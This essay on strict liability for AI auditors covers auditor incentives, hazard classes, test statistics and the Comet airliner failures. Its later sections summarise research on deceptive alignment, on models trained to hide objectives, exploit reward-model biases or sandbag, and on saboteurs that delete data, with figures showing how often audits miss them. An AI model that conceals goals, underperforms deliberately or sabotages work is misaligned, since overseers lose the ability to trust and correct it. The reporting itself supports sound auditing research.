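Proposals for strict liability in AI usually target developers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a model bill for American states called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*. It would make developers of the most powerful models pay for catastrophic harm regardless of fault. The threshold is 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, more than $1 billion of property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Only these developers could be liable under the bill, which does not mention auditors but does exempt suppliers of evaluation tools. It also voids any contract that would make someone else reimburse a developer for this liability, so a developer could not pass the cost to its auditor. *The AI Criminal Mastermind*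 (2026) considers criminal offences for developers that would not require proof of fault, and compares AI agents that escape control with chemicals that leak into a river.

### Why reputation may not discipline auditors

Opponents of auditor liability can argue that the risk to an auditor's reputation already gives it enough reason to be careful. It sells its opinion to many clients, and the opinion is worth buying only if other people trust it. One exposed failure could cost it more in future fees than any single client pays. For years many legal scholars thought this was the main reason to trust gatekeepers, and some thought it made liability unnecessary.

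The law professor Frank Partnoy disagreed in *Barbarians at the Gatekeepers?* (2001), which treats reputation as an asset that a rational firm will use up when doing so is profitable. In his example, a gatekeeper earns a $5 fee for certifying that securities worth $25 are worth $50. The false certificate is profitable if the firm expects to lose less than $5 in future fees, measured in today's money. Individual employees may have even less reason to protect the firm's name, because an annual bonus rewards that year's fees.

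The client's power to choose its auditor makes the temptation stronger. Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* (2026), compares AI auditors with the credit rating agencies before the financial crisis of 2008. Banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. If an agency would not give a security the top rating, AAA, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor. Agencies lost income immediately when they refused, while the penalties for lax ratings came about a decade later and never threatened the agencies' survival. Scholl expects California-style independent verification organizations to compete in the same way, doing the minimum the government requires as quickly and cheaply as they can. Some buyers of AI might prefer a lenient auditor, because other people would bear much of the risk.

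Partnoy argued seven years before the crisis that the agencies owed much of their success to the law. From 1973, American regulators wrote credit ratings into more and more of their rules for banks, insurers and pension funds. Companies that issued bonds therefore needed a rating from a recognised agency, whatever investors thought of its accuracy. He called this advantage a "regulatory license". Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, controlled 90% of the American market. Compulsory AI audits give auditors a similar advantage, since large developers in Illinois will have to buy an audit every year whether or not anyone trusts the auditor. The advantage is weaker in Illinois because the state does not restrict the work to a few recognised firms.

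The rating agencies are good evidence that reputation can fail, but weaker evidence for strict liability, because they also faced unusually little legal risk and more than one liability rule might have made them more careful. Reputation sometimes works. As Scholl acknowledges, Arthur Andersen's clients abandoned it after Enron. But governments have since avoided destroying large accounting firms for fear of leaving too few of them, and the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, were fined only $745,000. Scholl concludes that a market of competing auditors is the wrong way to make AI safe, and he does not call for strict liability.

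Customers may also be unable to tell a good auditor from a bad one. Suppose one AI system in 50 contains a serious hazard, and a careful auditor finds 90% of these hazards while a hasty one finds 60%. In 1,000 audits, the careful auditor passes two dangerous systems and the hasty one passes eight. If each conducts 20 audits a year, the careful auditor misses a hazard about once every 25 years and the hasty one about once every six. Customers might need decades to tell whether an auditor was hasty or just unlucky, and by then both auditors would probably have changed their methods.

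Many AI auditors are also too new to have much of a reputation. Langenbucher points out that some start-ups will work hard to build one, while others may find it more profitable to attract clients with overly positive certificates. Established accounting firms have reputations to protect, but they may also want to sell consulting to the companies they audit.

### Section 11 of the Securities Act

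The legal scholar Reinier Kraakman made the first general argument for gatekeeper liability in 1986, according to Partnoy. Penalising a firm for misconduct may not be enough if the misconduct is hard to detect, if the firm can't afford to pay, or if its managers profit at its expense. The law can then also penalise a gatekeeper whose approval the firm needs. But Kraakman rejected strict liability because he thought it would deter gatekeepers too much. He wanted them to be liable only if they had failed to investigate properly, though he admitted that courts were not necessarily good at judging this afterwards.

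Under Section 11 of the Securities Act, auditors have to prove they were diligent, rather than investors having to prove them careless. Underwriters (the investment banks that sell the shares) have the same due-diligence defence, and Langenbucher calls their liability "near-strict". The company issuing the shares has no such defence and is strictly liable for material misstatements in the offering document.

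The defence can be hard to establish. In *Escott v. BarChris* (1968), a federal court held underwriters, accountants and lawyers liable for inadequate investigations. The Securities and Exchange Commission later listed circumstances that courts should consider, but in 2001 Partnoy knew of no court that had dismissed a case based on that list. Rating agencies, however, had been exempt from Section 11 since 1982.

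A similar rule for AI auditors would help injured people who cannot find out what an auditor did. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) similarly argues that victims cannot prove a developer's negligence when the evidence is inside the developer's laboratory. But the auditor of the purchasing agent would still pay nothing under this rule, because it could prove that it worked as carefully as any competitor.

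### Strict liability with a limit

Partnoy proposed removing the due-diligence defence. He argued that courts often misjudge how much investigation was reasonable, and that gatekeepers perform about 50 standard steps to protect themselves in court, whether or not the steps are useful. Under his rule, a gatekeeper would pay a fixed percentage of what the company issuing the securities owed investors in a settlement or judgment. The gatekeeper and the company would agree on the percentage beforehand and publish it. The law would set a minimum, which might be the gatekeeper's fee or between 1% and 5% of the damages. Investors could take a higher percentage as a sign that the gatekeeper was more confident in the company's statements, and smaller gatekeepers could win business by offering one.

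In 2004 the Columbia law professor John Coffee proposed a different limit, which *Strict Liability for Gatekeepers* (Partnoy, 2004) describes and replies to. Coffee would also make gatekeepers other than lawyers pay without proof of fault, but would cap the amount at perhaps ten times the highest annual revenue they had recently received from the client. He thought this would bankrupt fewer firms. He also feared that the four remaining large accounting firms would all settle on the lowest percentage the law allowed, and that investors would ignore the percentage during a boom.

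The invented audit of the purchasing agent shows how far apart the proposals are. The auditor received $500,000, which is assumed to be its only income from the developer. The table shows what it would owe if the developer had to pay for the whole loss:

| Rule | Loss of $20 million | Loss of $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability without a limit | $20 million | $500 million |
| Partnoy's rule, with a 5% share | $1 million | $25 million |
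| Coffee's rule, with a cap of ten times revenue | $5 million | $5 million |

Partnoy objected that Coffee's cap ignores the size of the harm, so it would make gatekeepers too careful about small frauds and not careful enough about large ones. An auditor that charged a suspicious client more would also raise its own liability. He thought the fear of bankruptcy was exaggerated, because the average settlement in American securities class actions was about $15 million to $24 million in each year from 2000 to 2002, excluding one $3.5 billion settlement. Those figures are weak evidence that AI auditors would be safe from bankruptcy, because nobody has a comparable record of AI losses and 5% of a $1 billion disaster would be $50 million.

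Another difficulty with applying percentage liability to AI is that the gatekeeper pays only if its client has to pay. That works for share offerings, because Section 11 makes the issuing company strictly liable. An AI developer may escape liability if nobody can prove that it was careless or that its product was defective, and its auditor would then pay nothing. The rule would therefore work best alongside strict liability for developers. A legislature that wanted both could not simply copy the Future of Life Institute's bill, which exempts everyone but developers.

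### How liability affects the auditor's effort

Both proposals draw on an economic argument that the economist Steven Shavell set out in the 1980s. If a firm must pay for all the harm it could have prevented, it has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it averts. A court does not have to decide which precautions were reasonable. Adapted to auditing, the model has the auditor choose the level of effort, *e*, that makes this sum as small as possible:

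*c(e) + p(1 − d(e))L*

The first term, *c(e)*, is the cost of the auditor's work, and the second is the damages it can expect to pay. *p* is the chance that the system contains a hazard, *d(e)* is the chance that the audit finds it, and *L* is the amount the auditor pays if it misses the hazard and harm follows. The model assumes that a missed hazard always causes harm and that the developer fixes any hazard the auditor finds.

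More effort increases the first term and reduces the second. The auditor should keep working until another dollar of work would save less than a dollar in expected damages, which is the point where *c′(e) = p d′(e)L*. If *L* equals the whole harm, the auditor's total cost is also society's total cost of audits and accidents, so the cheapest level of effort for the auditor is also the cheapest for society. If *L* is zero, only its contract, reputation or conscience gives the auditor a reason to do any work.

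Suppose a system has a 2% chance of containing a hazard that would cause $500 million of harm. A basic audit has a 60% chance of finding the hazard, and another $2 million of work would raise that chance to 90%.

| | Basic audit | With $2 million of extra work |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a hazard is present and missed | 2% × 40% = 0.8% | 2% × 10% = 0.2% |
| Expected damages if the auditor can pay $500 million | $4 million | $1 million |
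| Expected damages if the auditor has only $50 million | $0.4 million | $0.1 million |

An auditor that can pay the full $500 million in damages will spend $2 million on the extra work, because the work cuts its expected damages by $3 million. An auditor with only $50 million would save just $0.3 million, so it skips the work, even though it would still prevent $3 million of expected harm to other people.

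### Auditors that cannot pay

Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it has too few assets to pay what it owes. Liability gives such a defendant no reason to prevent losses beyond those assets. In the example, the extra work is worthwhile for the auditor only if it has at least about $333 million in assets. Strict liability may therefore have little influence on a small auditor of a very dangerous system, even though it could bankrupt that auditor.

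Auditor liability would probably add less to victims' compensation in AI than in finance. One reason to sue an accountant is that a fraudulent company may have no money left when investors discover the fraud. An AI developer, however, is usually much richer than its auditor. Brundage and colleagues describe auditors as typically far less capitalised than either developers or insurers. Adding the auditor's assets to the developer's would often make little difference to what victims of a disaster could recover.

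A limit on liability affects an auditor's effort in the same way as a shortage of assets. If an auditor earned $5 million from the developer, Coffee's tenfold cap would be $50 million, and the auditor would again save $300,000 by doing the extra work. Under percentage liability with a 5% share, it would owe $25 million and save $150,000. It would spend the $2 million on extra work only if its share exceeded two-thirds. Limits make strict liability easier for auditors to survive, but they weaken the incentive that mainly justifies it. A limited rule would still encourage cheaper improvements, such as a $100,000 test that detected just as much.

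Insurance could restore some of the incentive. Suppose the law required the auditor to carry $500 million of cover. If the insurer inspected the auditor's methods and charged $3 million less for the more thorough audit, the auditor would do the extra work. The auditor would have no financial reason to do that work if the premium were the same either way. Partnoy warned that allowing gatekeepers to insure all their risks would eliminate deterrence. The incentive therefore depends on whether insurers can judge the quality of an AI audit, which customers struggle to do.

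Another possibility is to penalise near misses. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* argues that ordinary liability cannot control risks too large to insure, because a company has no financial reason to care about harm beyond what it can pay. It proposes punitive damages when an AI system causes a small accident that could easily have been a catastrophe. These would apply to the people or companies responsible for the system, but a legislature could extend them to auditors. An auditor with $50 million might be able to pay for several near misses, but only a tenth of the damages for one $500 million disaster.

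### What a negligence court would need to know

In theory, a negligence rule can make the auditor work just as hard. Economists often define negligence by a formula named after the American judge Learned Hand, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. The extra work costs $2 million and prevents $3 million of expected harm, so a court applying the formula would require it. An auditor that skipped the work would expect to pay 2% × 30% × $500 million, or $3 million, for hazards that a careful audit would have found, so it would rather spend the $2 million. Limited assets weaken this incentive too, because an auditor with $50 million would again expect to pay only $0.3 million.

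To reach that result the court would need to know several things:

- how likely the hazard seemed at the time of the audit (2%);
- how much harm it could have caused ($500 million);
- how often the basic and the more thorough audits would have found it (60% and 90%);
- what the extra work would have cost ($2 million).

Small mistakes by the court can reverse the answer. If the court thought the extra work would have raised the chance of detection only to 75%, it would value the work at $1.5 million and excuse the auditor for skipping it. If the court had just heard about a disaster and put the original risk at 5% instead of 2%, it would value the work at $7.5 million and might demand far more of auditors than is worthwhile. *Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* argues that even small errors in applying the Hand formula, equally likely in either direction, substantially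 distort how much care people take.

That article also defends negligence for some harms between parties who chose to deal with each other, because strict liability can give victims too little reason to protect themselves. The wholesaler could have capped its purchasing agent's payments. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car had no comparable choice, so the case for strict liability is stronger when the victim is a bystander.

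In practice, a court judging negligence would probably ask what other competent auditors do, which is a serious weakness in a young industry. If no auditor does the extra $2 million of work, an auditor that omits it looks reasonable, even though the work would be worthwhile. Negligence also doesn't reward an auditor for inventing a better test, since doing what its competitors do is already enough to avoid liability. Under strict liability, an auditor benefits from a better test because it will not have to pay for the additional hazards it finds. The auditor of the purchasing agent would then have had a reason to test agents in pairs before anyone else did.

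Under strict liability, the court needs to establish only that the auditor's approval contributed to the harm and how large the harm was. The auditor has to estimate the other quantities itself. It usually knows more than a judge about its own tests, but it may know very little about a new kind of hazard. If no extra work would have helped find the hazard, *d* stays the same however much the auditor spends, and liability cannot improve its search.

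The two rules also differ in who bears the $1 million of expected harm that remains in the example after the extra work. Under negligence, victims bear it unless someone else compensates them. Under strict liability, the auditor bears it and will try to recover it through its fee. If the auditor can tell which systems are more dangerous, audits of those systems should cost more, which might discourage developers from releasing them. If it cannot, it will charge every developer for the average risk, so responsible developers will subsidise reckless ones.

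### Why not just make the developer pay?

Langenbucher rejects strict liability for AI gatekeepers partly because an auditor with limited access is not the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The example supports her, because an auditor that finds a hazard prevents nothing unless the developer fixes it. If the developer were liable for the full $500 million and could pay it, it would buy the extra work even if the auditor faced no liability, spending $2 million to avoid $3 million of expected damages.

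That reasoning assumes the developer can tell whether an audit is thorough. If it cannot, a hasty auditor can charge for the extra work without doing it properly. Making the auditor share the loss gives it a reason to do the work it sold. Auditor liability is also more useful when the developer is too poor to pay, can avoid liability, or has managers who care more about the next release than about a lawsuit years later. Kraakman used much the same weaknesses to justify gatekeeper liability in finance.

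Langenbucher also argues that AI laws are too vague for strict liability, because auditors and insurers cannot predict who will win a lawsuit. This objection may apply even more strongly to negligence, where a court has to decide what the vague standards required of the auditor. Strict liability avoids that question, although the parties could still argue about causation and the scope of the audit. Her point about access is harder to answer. An auditor that sees only what the developer shows it may be unable to improve its chance of detecting a risk, however much it spends. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for auditors that can demand the access they need and refuse approval if they do not get it.

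## What makes a risk novel, and when a test can detect it

The Future Society objects to strict liability on the grounds that auditors cannot audit for "novel risks". People use that phrase for hazards nobody has thought of, hazards many people worry about but cannot measure, and hazards that appear only after thousands of businesses have installed a system. An auditor's chance of finding the hazard differs greatly between these cases. In the strict sense, a risk is novel if nothing of its kind has happened before and no validated test for it exists at the time of the audit. A test is validated if somebody has checked its results against what happens in real use.

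### Four classes of hazard

| Class | What people know at the time of the audit | AI example |
|---|---|---|
| Testable | They know of the hazard and have a valid test for it | A chatbot gives instructions for making chlorine gas |
| Untestable | They know of the hazard but have no valid test for it | A model behaves well during tests and pursues other aims afterwards |
| Discoverable | Nobody has listed the hazard, but an open-ended search could reveal it | A purchasing agent guesses the exchange rate when its currency service fails |
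| Emergent | The hazard arises only in use, when the system meets people or other systems | Two copies of a purchasing agent take each other's messages for human approvals |

The chlorine example comes from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025). The researchers, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, generated 100,000 questions about each of 19 dangerous substances and checked whether a model's answers contained a telltale keyword. The check is crude, but everyone agrees on what the model should not do and how to recognise it, so an auditor that skips such a test cannot claim that the risk was novel.

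A model that behaves well only during tests is harder to catch. Researchers call this hazard deceptive alignment, and Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023) names it as the laboratory's first target. A model that recognises a test and hides its aims gives the same answers as an honest one, so a pass proves little. The risk is "untestable" only in this sense, because a model that deceives clumsily may still fail, and a failure may prove a great deal.

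Suppose an AI agent that pays invoices fills in an exchange rate from memory whenever its currency service is down, and so sometimes pays ten times the amount due. No checklist mentions this fault, but a tester who disconnects services at random or reads strange entries in the logs could still find it.

In the invented audit described earlier, two copies of an agent approve each other's payments. The auditor ran 3,000 sessions with a single agent, and three million more would not have exposed the flaw, because it occurs only when two agents interact.

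Testable hazards are never novel in the strict sense. A hazard that can't be tested for is novel only if nothing like it has happened before, though researchers may have discussed it for years. The objection to strict liability is strongest for emergent hazards and for discoverable ones that are expensive to find.

The economist Frank Knight drew a related distinction in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921). He used "risk" when people know how often each outcome occurs in a group of similar cases, either by calculation or from past records, and "uncertainty" when nobody can form such a group, usually because the situation is too unusual. Knight explained that a business that knows every possible outcome and its probability can treat its losses over many ventures as a fixed cost. An auditor could do this with a testable hazard. The careful auditor in the earlier example still expected to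 pay $1 million in damages per audit, and it could add that sum to its fee. It has no comparable figure for the other three classes.

The two distinctions do not match exactly. An auditor may have a good test for dangerous instructions even if nobody knows how often a reader would use them to hurt somebody. Knight thought that even true uncertainties showed some regularity in large groups. An insurer covering hundreds of AI auditors might learn roughly how often unforeseen hazards cause losses, even if it could not predict any of them. But Knight made an exception for events "so revolutionary and unexpected" that they hardly count as errors of judgment, and past losses would be a poor guide to those.

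### Detectability depends on the audit

Detectability is the chance that an audit with a given method, access, time and budget finds a hazard that is present, so the same hazard can be easy for one audit to find and impossible for another. In the earlier model of an auditor's incentives, this chance was simplified to *d(e)*, which depends only on effort.

Budget is the simplest of the four to calculate. Suppose a flaw shows itself in a fraction *p* of sessions, independently each time, and the tester always recognises it. The chance of seeing it at least once in *n* sessions is

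*d = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

If the purchasing agent makes an unapproved payment in one session out of 10,000, an audit of 3,000 sessions has a 26% chance of including at least one such payment, and an audit of 30,000 has a 95% chance.

A hazard's class can change when auditors change their methods. The flaw in the paired agents is emergent for an auditor that examines one agent at a time, but discoverable for an auditor that runs several copies together. It becomes testable once auditors have agreed on a standard paired test and checked that the test predicts failures in real use. Even then, an auditor whose contract allows access to only one copy cannot find the flaw.

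The better method does not have to involve running the system. Engineers use failure mode and effects analysis to go through a design part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. In a related technique, system-theoretic process analysis, they examine the instructions that pass between people and machines and ask when each could be unsafe. An analyst using it on the purchasing agent would ask who can issue an approval and how the agent identifies the sender. Those questions might expose the flaw before anyone had tested a pair. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Rismani and colleagues that found both techniques useful for spotting hazards in machine learning that involve people as well as software. The research also found that developers need to keep monitoring the system after release.

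What a test can detect also depends on the tester's access to the model. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous question 9,999 times out of 10,000 and answers it once. A tester who sees only the model's replies must ask about 30,000 times to have a 95% chance of getting the answer. A tester who can see the probability the model gives to each possible next word can calculate in a single step the chance of one particular dangerous reply. Jones and colleagues used this shortcut for most of their experiments. It covers only the exact wording the tester chose, so it can miss replies that give the same information in other words.

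Apollo Research similarly points out that what a model can do in a test depends on its "affordances", the resources and opportunities available to it. Testing a model without internet access may reveal little about what it would do online.

A longer audit allows more tests, which can make hazards easier to find, but its findings can become outdated as users discover new ways to get more out of the model. A testable hazard can also become untestable. If a new model learns to recognise the questions that exposed dishonesty in earlier models, those questions are no longer a valid test for dishonesty.

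### What a run of clean tests proves

An auditor that finds no failures in *n* tests can still say something about how common failures might be. If the system fails in a fraction *p* of uses, the chance that *n* independent tests all pass is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. The highest failure rate that would still leave a 5% chance of a clean run is the solution of

*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

which is *p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*, or about *3/n* when *n* is large. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

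Surgeons have the same problem when they report operations without a serious complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied the rule to published studies of keyhole surgery on the appendix and gall bladder. None of the studies had recorded an injury to a major blood vessel that led to death or the loss of a limb. The highest rate of such injuries still compatible with the results ranged from 0.4% to 12% of operations, depending on the study.

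For the purchasing agent, 3,000 clean sessions give an upper bound of one unapproved payment in 1,000 sessions. With 10,000 clean tests, the bound falls to three in 10,000. If customers then use the system 100 million times, it could still fail up to 30,000 times without exceeding that bound. The auditor would need 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure in 100 million uses. At one cent each, the tests would cost $3 million, which a large developer could afford. At $10 each, a more plausible price for a long task that someone has to check, they would cost $3 billion.

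Eypasch and colleagues call the bound a good estimate of the worst case compatible with the data. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, so someone who uses the bound as a best guess will be too pessimistic. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that this pessimism compounds when people combine several probabilities. An auditor that tested for 20 hazards and added up the 20 bounds would greatly overstate the total danger, because it is very unlikely that every hazard is as common as its bound allows.

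Tests that do not resemble real use cause a more serious error in the other direction. The rule depends on each test being an independent draw from the same mixture of situations that customers will create. Ten thousand tests in English provide little evidence about failures in Welsh, and 10,000 slight variations on one question may amount to only a few independent tests. Criminals also search for questions that trigger failures and share the ones they find, so a failure rare among ordinary users can become common within days. Jones and colleagues note that developers can narrow the gap between tests and real use by collecting questions from a trial release, but that use may still change afterward.

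They also learned more from the same number of tests by measuring each question's "elicitation probability", the chance that it produces the dangerous answer on any one attempt. Some questions had a small chance of producing it, which a pass/fail test would usually record only as a refusal. The researchers took the ten questions with the highest probabilities and converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest score they could expect rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of questions, so they could extend the line from hundreds of questions to tens of thousands.

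They checked the method by forecasting the most dangerous question among 90,000 from a sample of 900. For 86% of these forecasts on chemical and biological misuse, the true probability was within a factor of ten of the prediction. The method underestimated the probability in about a third of all such tests, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. An audit that used it could warn of a failure it had never seen. But the method needs a known hazard and test questions that resemble real ones. Its results also depend heavily on which few questions score highest, and the experiments did not include attackers who adapt to the model's refusals.

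### Why failing to find a danger does not show there is none

An auditor can prove that a danger exists with a single success, such as getting a model to write working code that breaks into a bank. If the auditor tries for four weeks and fails, it has shown only that its own staff could not get such code with the methods, tools and time they had. The model may lack the ability, or it might produce the code if given a better-phrased request, different tools or some extra training. It might also have detected the test and deliberately underperformed.

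Developers nevertheless often rely on failed attempts. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) discusses the "inability argument", which holds that a system is safe because it could not cause serious harm even if it tried. This can form part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper's illustrative example allows for a year of improvement in prompts and in the software around the model, and for extra training with more than 10% of the computing power of the original training. Once users exceed those allowances, the developer must write a new safety case. The conclusion is therefore temporary, and the developer has to guess how fast other people will learn to use the model.

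The same example defines unacceptable risk as at least a one-in-ten-million chance per year of an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Under the rule of three, showing from experience alone that a system was safer than that would require about 30 million years of operation without such an event. Nobody can supply that evidence, so the case has to rest on an argument about what the system can do. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that researchers do not yet know how to assure the safety of future systems with much more dangerous capabilities.

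When an audit finds no hazard, that is evidence that none exists, and the evidence is stronger the more likely the audit was to find one. In the earlier example, a pass from the more thorough audit cut the chance of a hidden hazard from 2% to about 0.2%. If the audit could not have found the hazard, the chance would have stayed at 2% after a pass, however many tests the auditor ran.

Auditors seldom know what share of hazards their methods would find. They can estimate it by planting hazards in a system and counting how many a second team finds. Such trials are useful for testable hazards and some discoverable ones, but much less so for hazards unlike anything the planters imagined. An auditor can therefore justify a detection rate such as 90% for one named hazard but not for "all serious hazards".

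Apollo Research argues that an audit can be worthwhile without catching everything, because finding some flaws lowers the risk. But it also warns that audits can create false confidence.

### The de Havilland Comet

Experts can easily misclassify a hazard, as they did with the first jet airliner, the de Havilland Comet. It began carrying passengers on 2 May 1952 with a full British certificate of airworthiness. On 10 January 1954 one broke up in the air near Elba, killing all 35 people on board. On 8 April another came down near Naples, killing 21.

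Metal fatigue, the cracking that occurs when metal is repeatedly bent or stretched, caused the crash at Elba. A jet at high altitude has to keep its cabin at a much higher pressure than the air outside, so its metal skin stretches on each flight and relaxes on landing. Engineers already knew about fatigue. According to Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter*, the government's lawyer opened the public inquiry by citing Nevil Shute's novel *No Highway*, in which a scientist predicts that fatigue will bring down an airliner.

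De Havilland had tested more than the rules required. It built sections of the cabin and pumped them up to twice the pressure difference of normal flight, according to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955). The company believed that a cabin that survived this would not fail from fatigue in service. Other experts agreed, including those at the Air Registration Board, the independent body that investigated aircraft before certification. Nobody realised until about the middle of 1952 that pressurised cabins needed further precautions against fatigue.

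When officials began to propose such precautions, de Havilland took the front section it had already used for the strength tests and applied normal flight pressure about 16,000 more times, until the section cracked at the corner of a window. The result looked reassuring because the company expected a Comet to make about 10,000 flights in its life. But the Elba aircraft broke up after only 1,290 pressurised flights, and the Naples aircraft after about 900, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

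The earlier strength test, at twice the normal pressure, had permanently stretched the most heavily stressed metal around the window corners. When the pressure returned to normal, that slight stretch reduced the stress at those points, so the section lasted far longer than a new cabin would have. The court thought this was at least part of the explanation. The section also differed from a real cabin in having fewer windows and a stiff wall at its open end, close to the critical windows.

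Investigators at the Royal Aircraft Establishment, a government research centre, found the weakness by putting an entire Comet in a tank and repeatedly pumping water into its cabin. That aircraft had already made 1,230 pressurised flights, and its cabin failed after the equivalent of 1,830 more.

Before the crashes, cabin fatigue was an untestable hazard, though de Havilland and the Air Registration Board treated it as testable. They knew of the hazard, but their test for it was invalid. They could have run a valid one. Engineers already loaded aircraft wings repeatedly to check for fatigue, and they could have done the same to a complete cabin that had not been used for strength tests. This would have had a high chance of revealing how short the cabin's life was, while de Havilland's method had almost none. It would have required the expense of building a second cabin.

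After the Elba crash, de Havilland modified the Comets to deal with every cause its engineers could imagine, including fatigue in the wings, but not fatigue in the cabin. Comets returned to service on 23 March 1954, and the Naples crash followed 16 days later. After the inquiry, engineers could test properly for cabin fatigue. Since July 1956, British rules have required a fatigue test on a complete cabin that engineers have not already used for strength tests.

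The rule of three would not have fixed the original test, because the 16,000 pressure cycles were not independent. All of them used one section of one cabin. As a test of how long Comet cabins last, it had an *n* of 1, and that one specimen was unlike the aircraft in service. An AI developer can create the same problem by training a model on the questions an auditor will ask, so that the model passes for a reason that will not help its users.

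The court did not blame de Havilland, given what engineers knew at the time. But its report records that R. H. T. Harper, the company's chief structural engineer, testified that he knew the strength tests might have lengthened the section's life. He had considered 16,000 cycles a large enough margin to cover any such effect. A certifier that relied on the summary of the fatigue test would have seen a cabin outlast its expected life by more than half. It could have discovered why the result was unreliable only by asking what de Havilland had done to the section before the test.

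## What current AI audits find and what they miss

The best evidence of how often AI auditors find hidden faults comes from blind audits, in which one group of researchers plants a fault in a model and a second group looks for it without knowing what it is. The auditors usually found faults that the model did little to hide, but they often missed faults that the first group had trained the model to conceal.

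### Blind audits of models with planted faults

In early 2025 Anthropic asked four teams to investigate a model with a hidden objective. Developers often train a model by having a second model, called a reward model, score its answers. Reward models are biased and overrate certain kinds of answer. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, explain that Anthropic had trained the model to exploit those biases and to hide that it was doing so. The three teams that discovered the objective could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which failed to discover it, could only exchange messages with the model.

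Four attempts on one model are too few to estimate a detection rate, and people who have learned the answer cannot try the puzzle again. Anthropic avoided both problems by giving the same puzzle to AI agents, which can start afresh any number of times. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts. When researchers pooled the findings of many agents run in parallel, the rate rose to 42%. These figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic had also used the puzzle while developing them. A different agent, which held hundreds of conversations with each model, found seven out of ten planted behaviours, but a human had to read the suspicious conversations it produced.

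*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a larger set of models to better estimate how often audits find hidden behaviours. The researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained them not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model and submitted ten guesses, succeeding if any guess was right. It succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied openings for the model to complete.

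The success rate also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged across all the tools, the agent identified 51.3% of behaviours in the easiest group of models, which had learned the behaviours from documents describing them, and 22.2% in the hardest group, which had learned from examples and then had stricter training against confessing. An auditor of a commercial model cannot know which group a real hidden fault would resemble. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, so a stronger model might do better.

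*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a harder exercise run by the UK's AI Security Institute. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test to hide an ability. The auditors received five models, two of which were sandbagging, and had 160 person-hours to decide which. They classified one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three honest models. Tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the auditors got two right.

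Anthropic's auditors did much better against models that did not hide their behaviour. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher working with an automated auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, and was more than 97% sure about the saboteurs. The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but the examples were lost in the averages and summaries of about 2,100 conversations. The researcher found them by reading the conversations with the highest scores for worrying behaviour.

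That result is reassuring about crude faults, but Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteur models to evade an audit. They name concealment, subtler sabotage and awareness of being tested as the next things to study. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, has published an assessment whose author is unsure whether current methods alone would reliably catch a frontier model with harmful aims a year from now.

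### Auditing the developer's research

Auditors often have to judge a developer's own experiments, and a fault in them could make a dangerous model look safe. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people can judge such experiments. An expert researcher carried out ten small safety studies honestly, then repeated them while trying to reach a false conclusion, producing 12 sabotaged versions. Twenty-five auditors each received complete records of one or more studies and had 90 minutes per study. They could rerun the experiments and use AI assistants.

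The auditors could barely tell sabotaged studies from honest ones. In a randomly chosen pair of audits, one of a sabotaged study and one of an honest study, the auditor of the sabotaged study was more suspicious 59% of the time, which was statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Auditors fully identified a planted flaw in 17% of the cases where they could have. For 16 of the 33 flaws, no auditor identified even part of the flaw.

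False alarms were a serious problem too. At one threshold of suspicion, the auditors flagged 51% of sabotaged studies and 31% of honest ones. Half the studies in the exercise were supposed to be sabotaged, but sabotage would probably be much rarer in practice. Suppose one study in 100 is sabotaged and an auditor reviews 10,000:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sabotaged studies | 51 | 49 |
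| 9,900 honest studies | 3,069 | 6,831 |

Only 51 of the 3,120 flagged studies (1.6%) would be sabotaged. A pass would lower the chance of sabotage only from 1% to about 0.7%. An auditor this inaccurate could avoid missing sabotage only by rejecting a lot of honest work.

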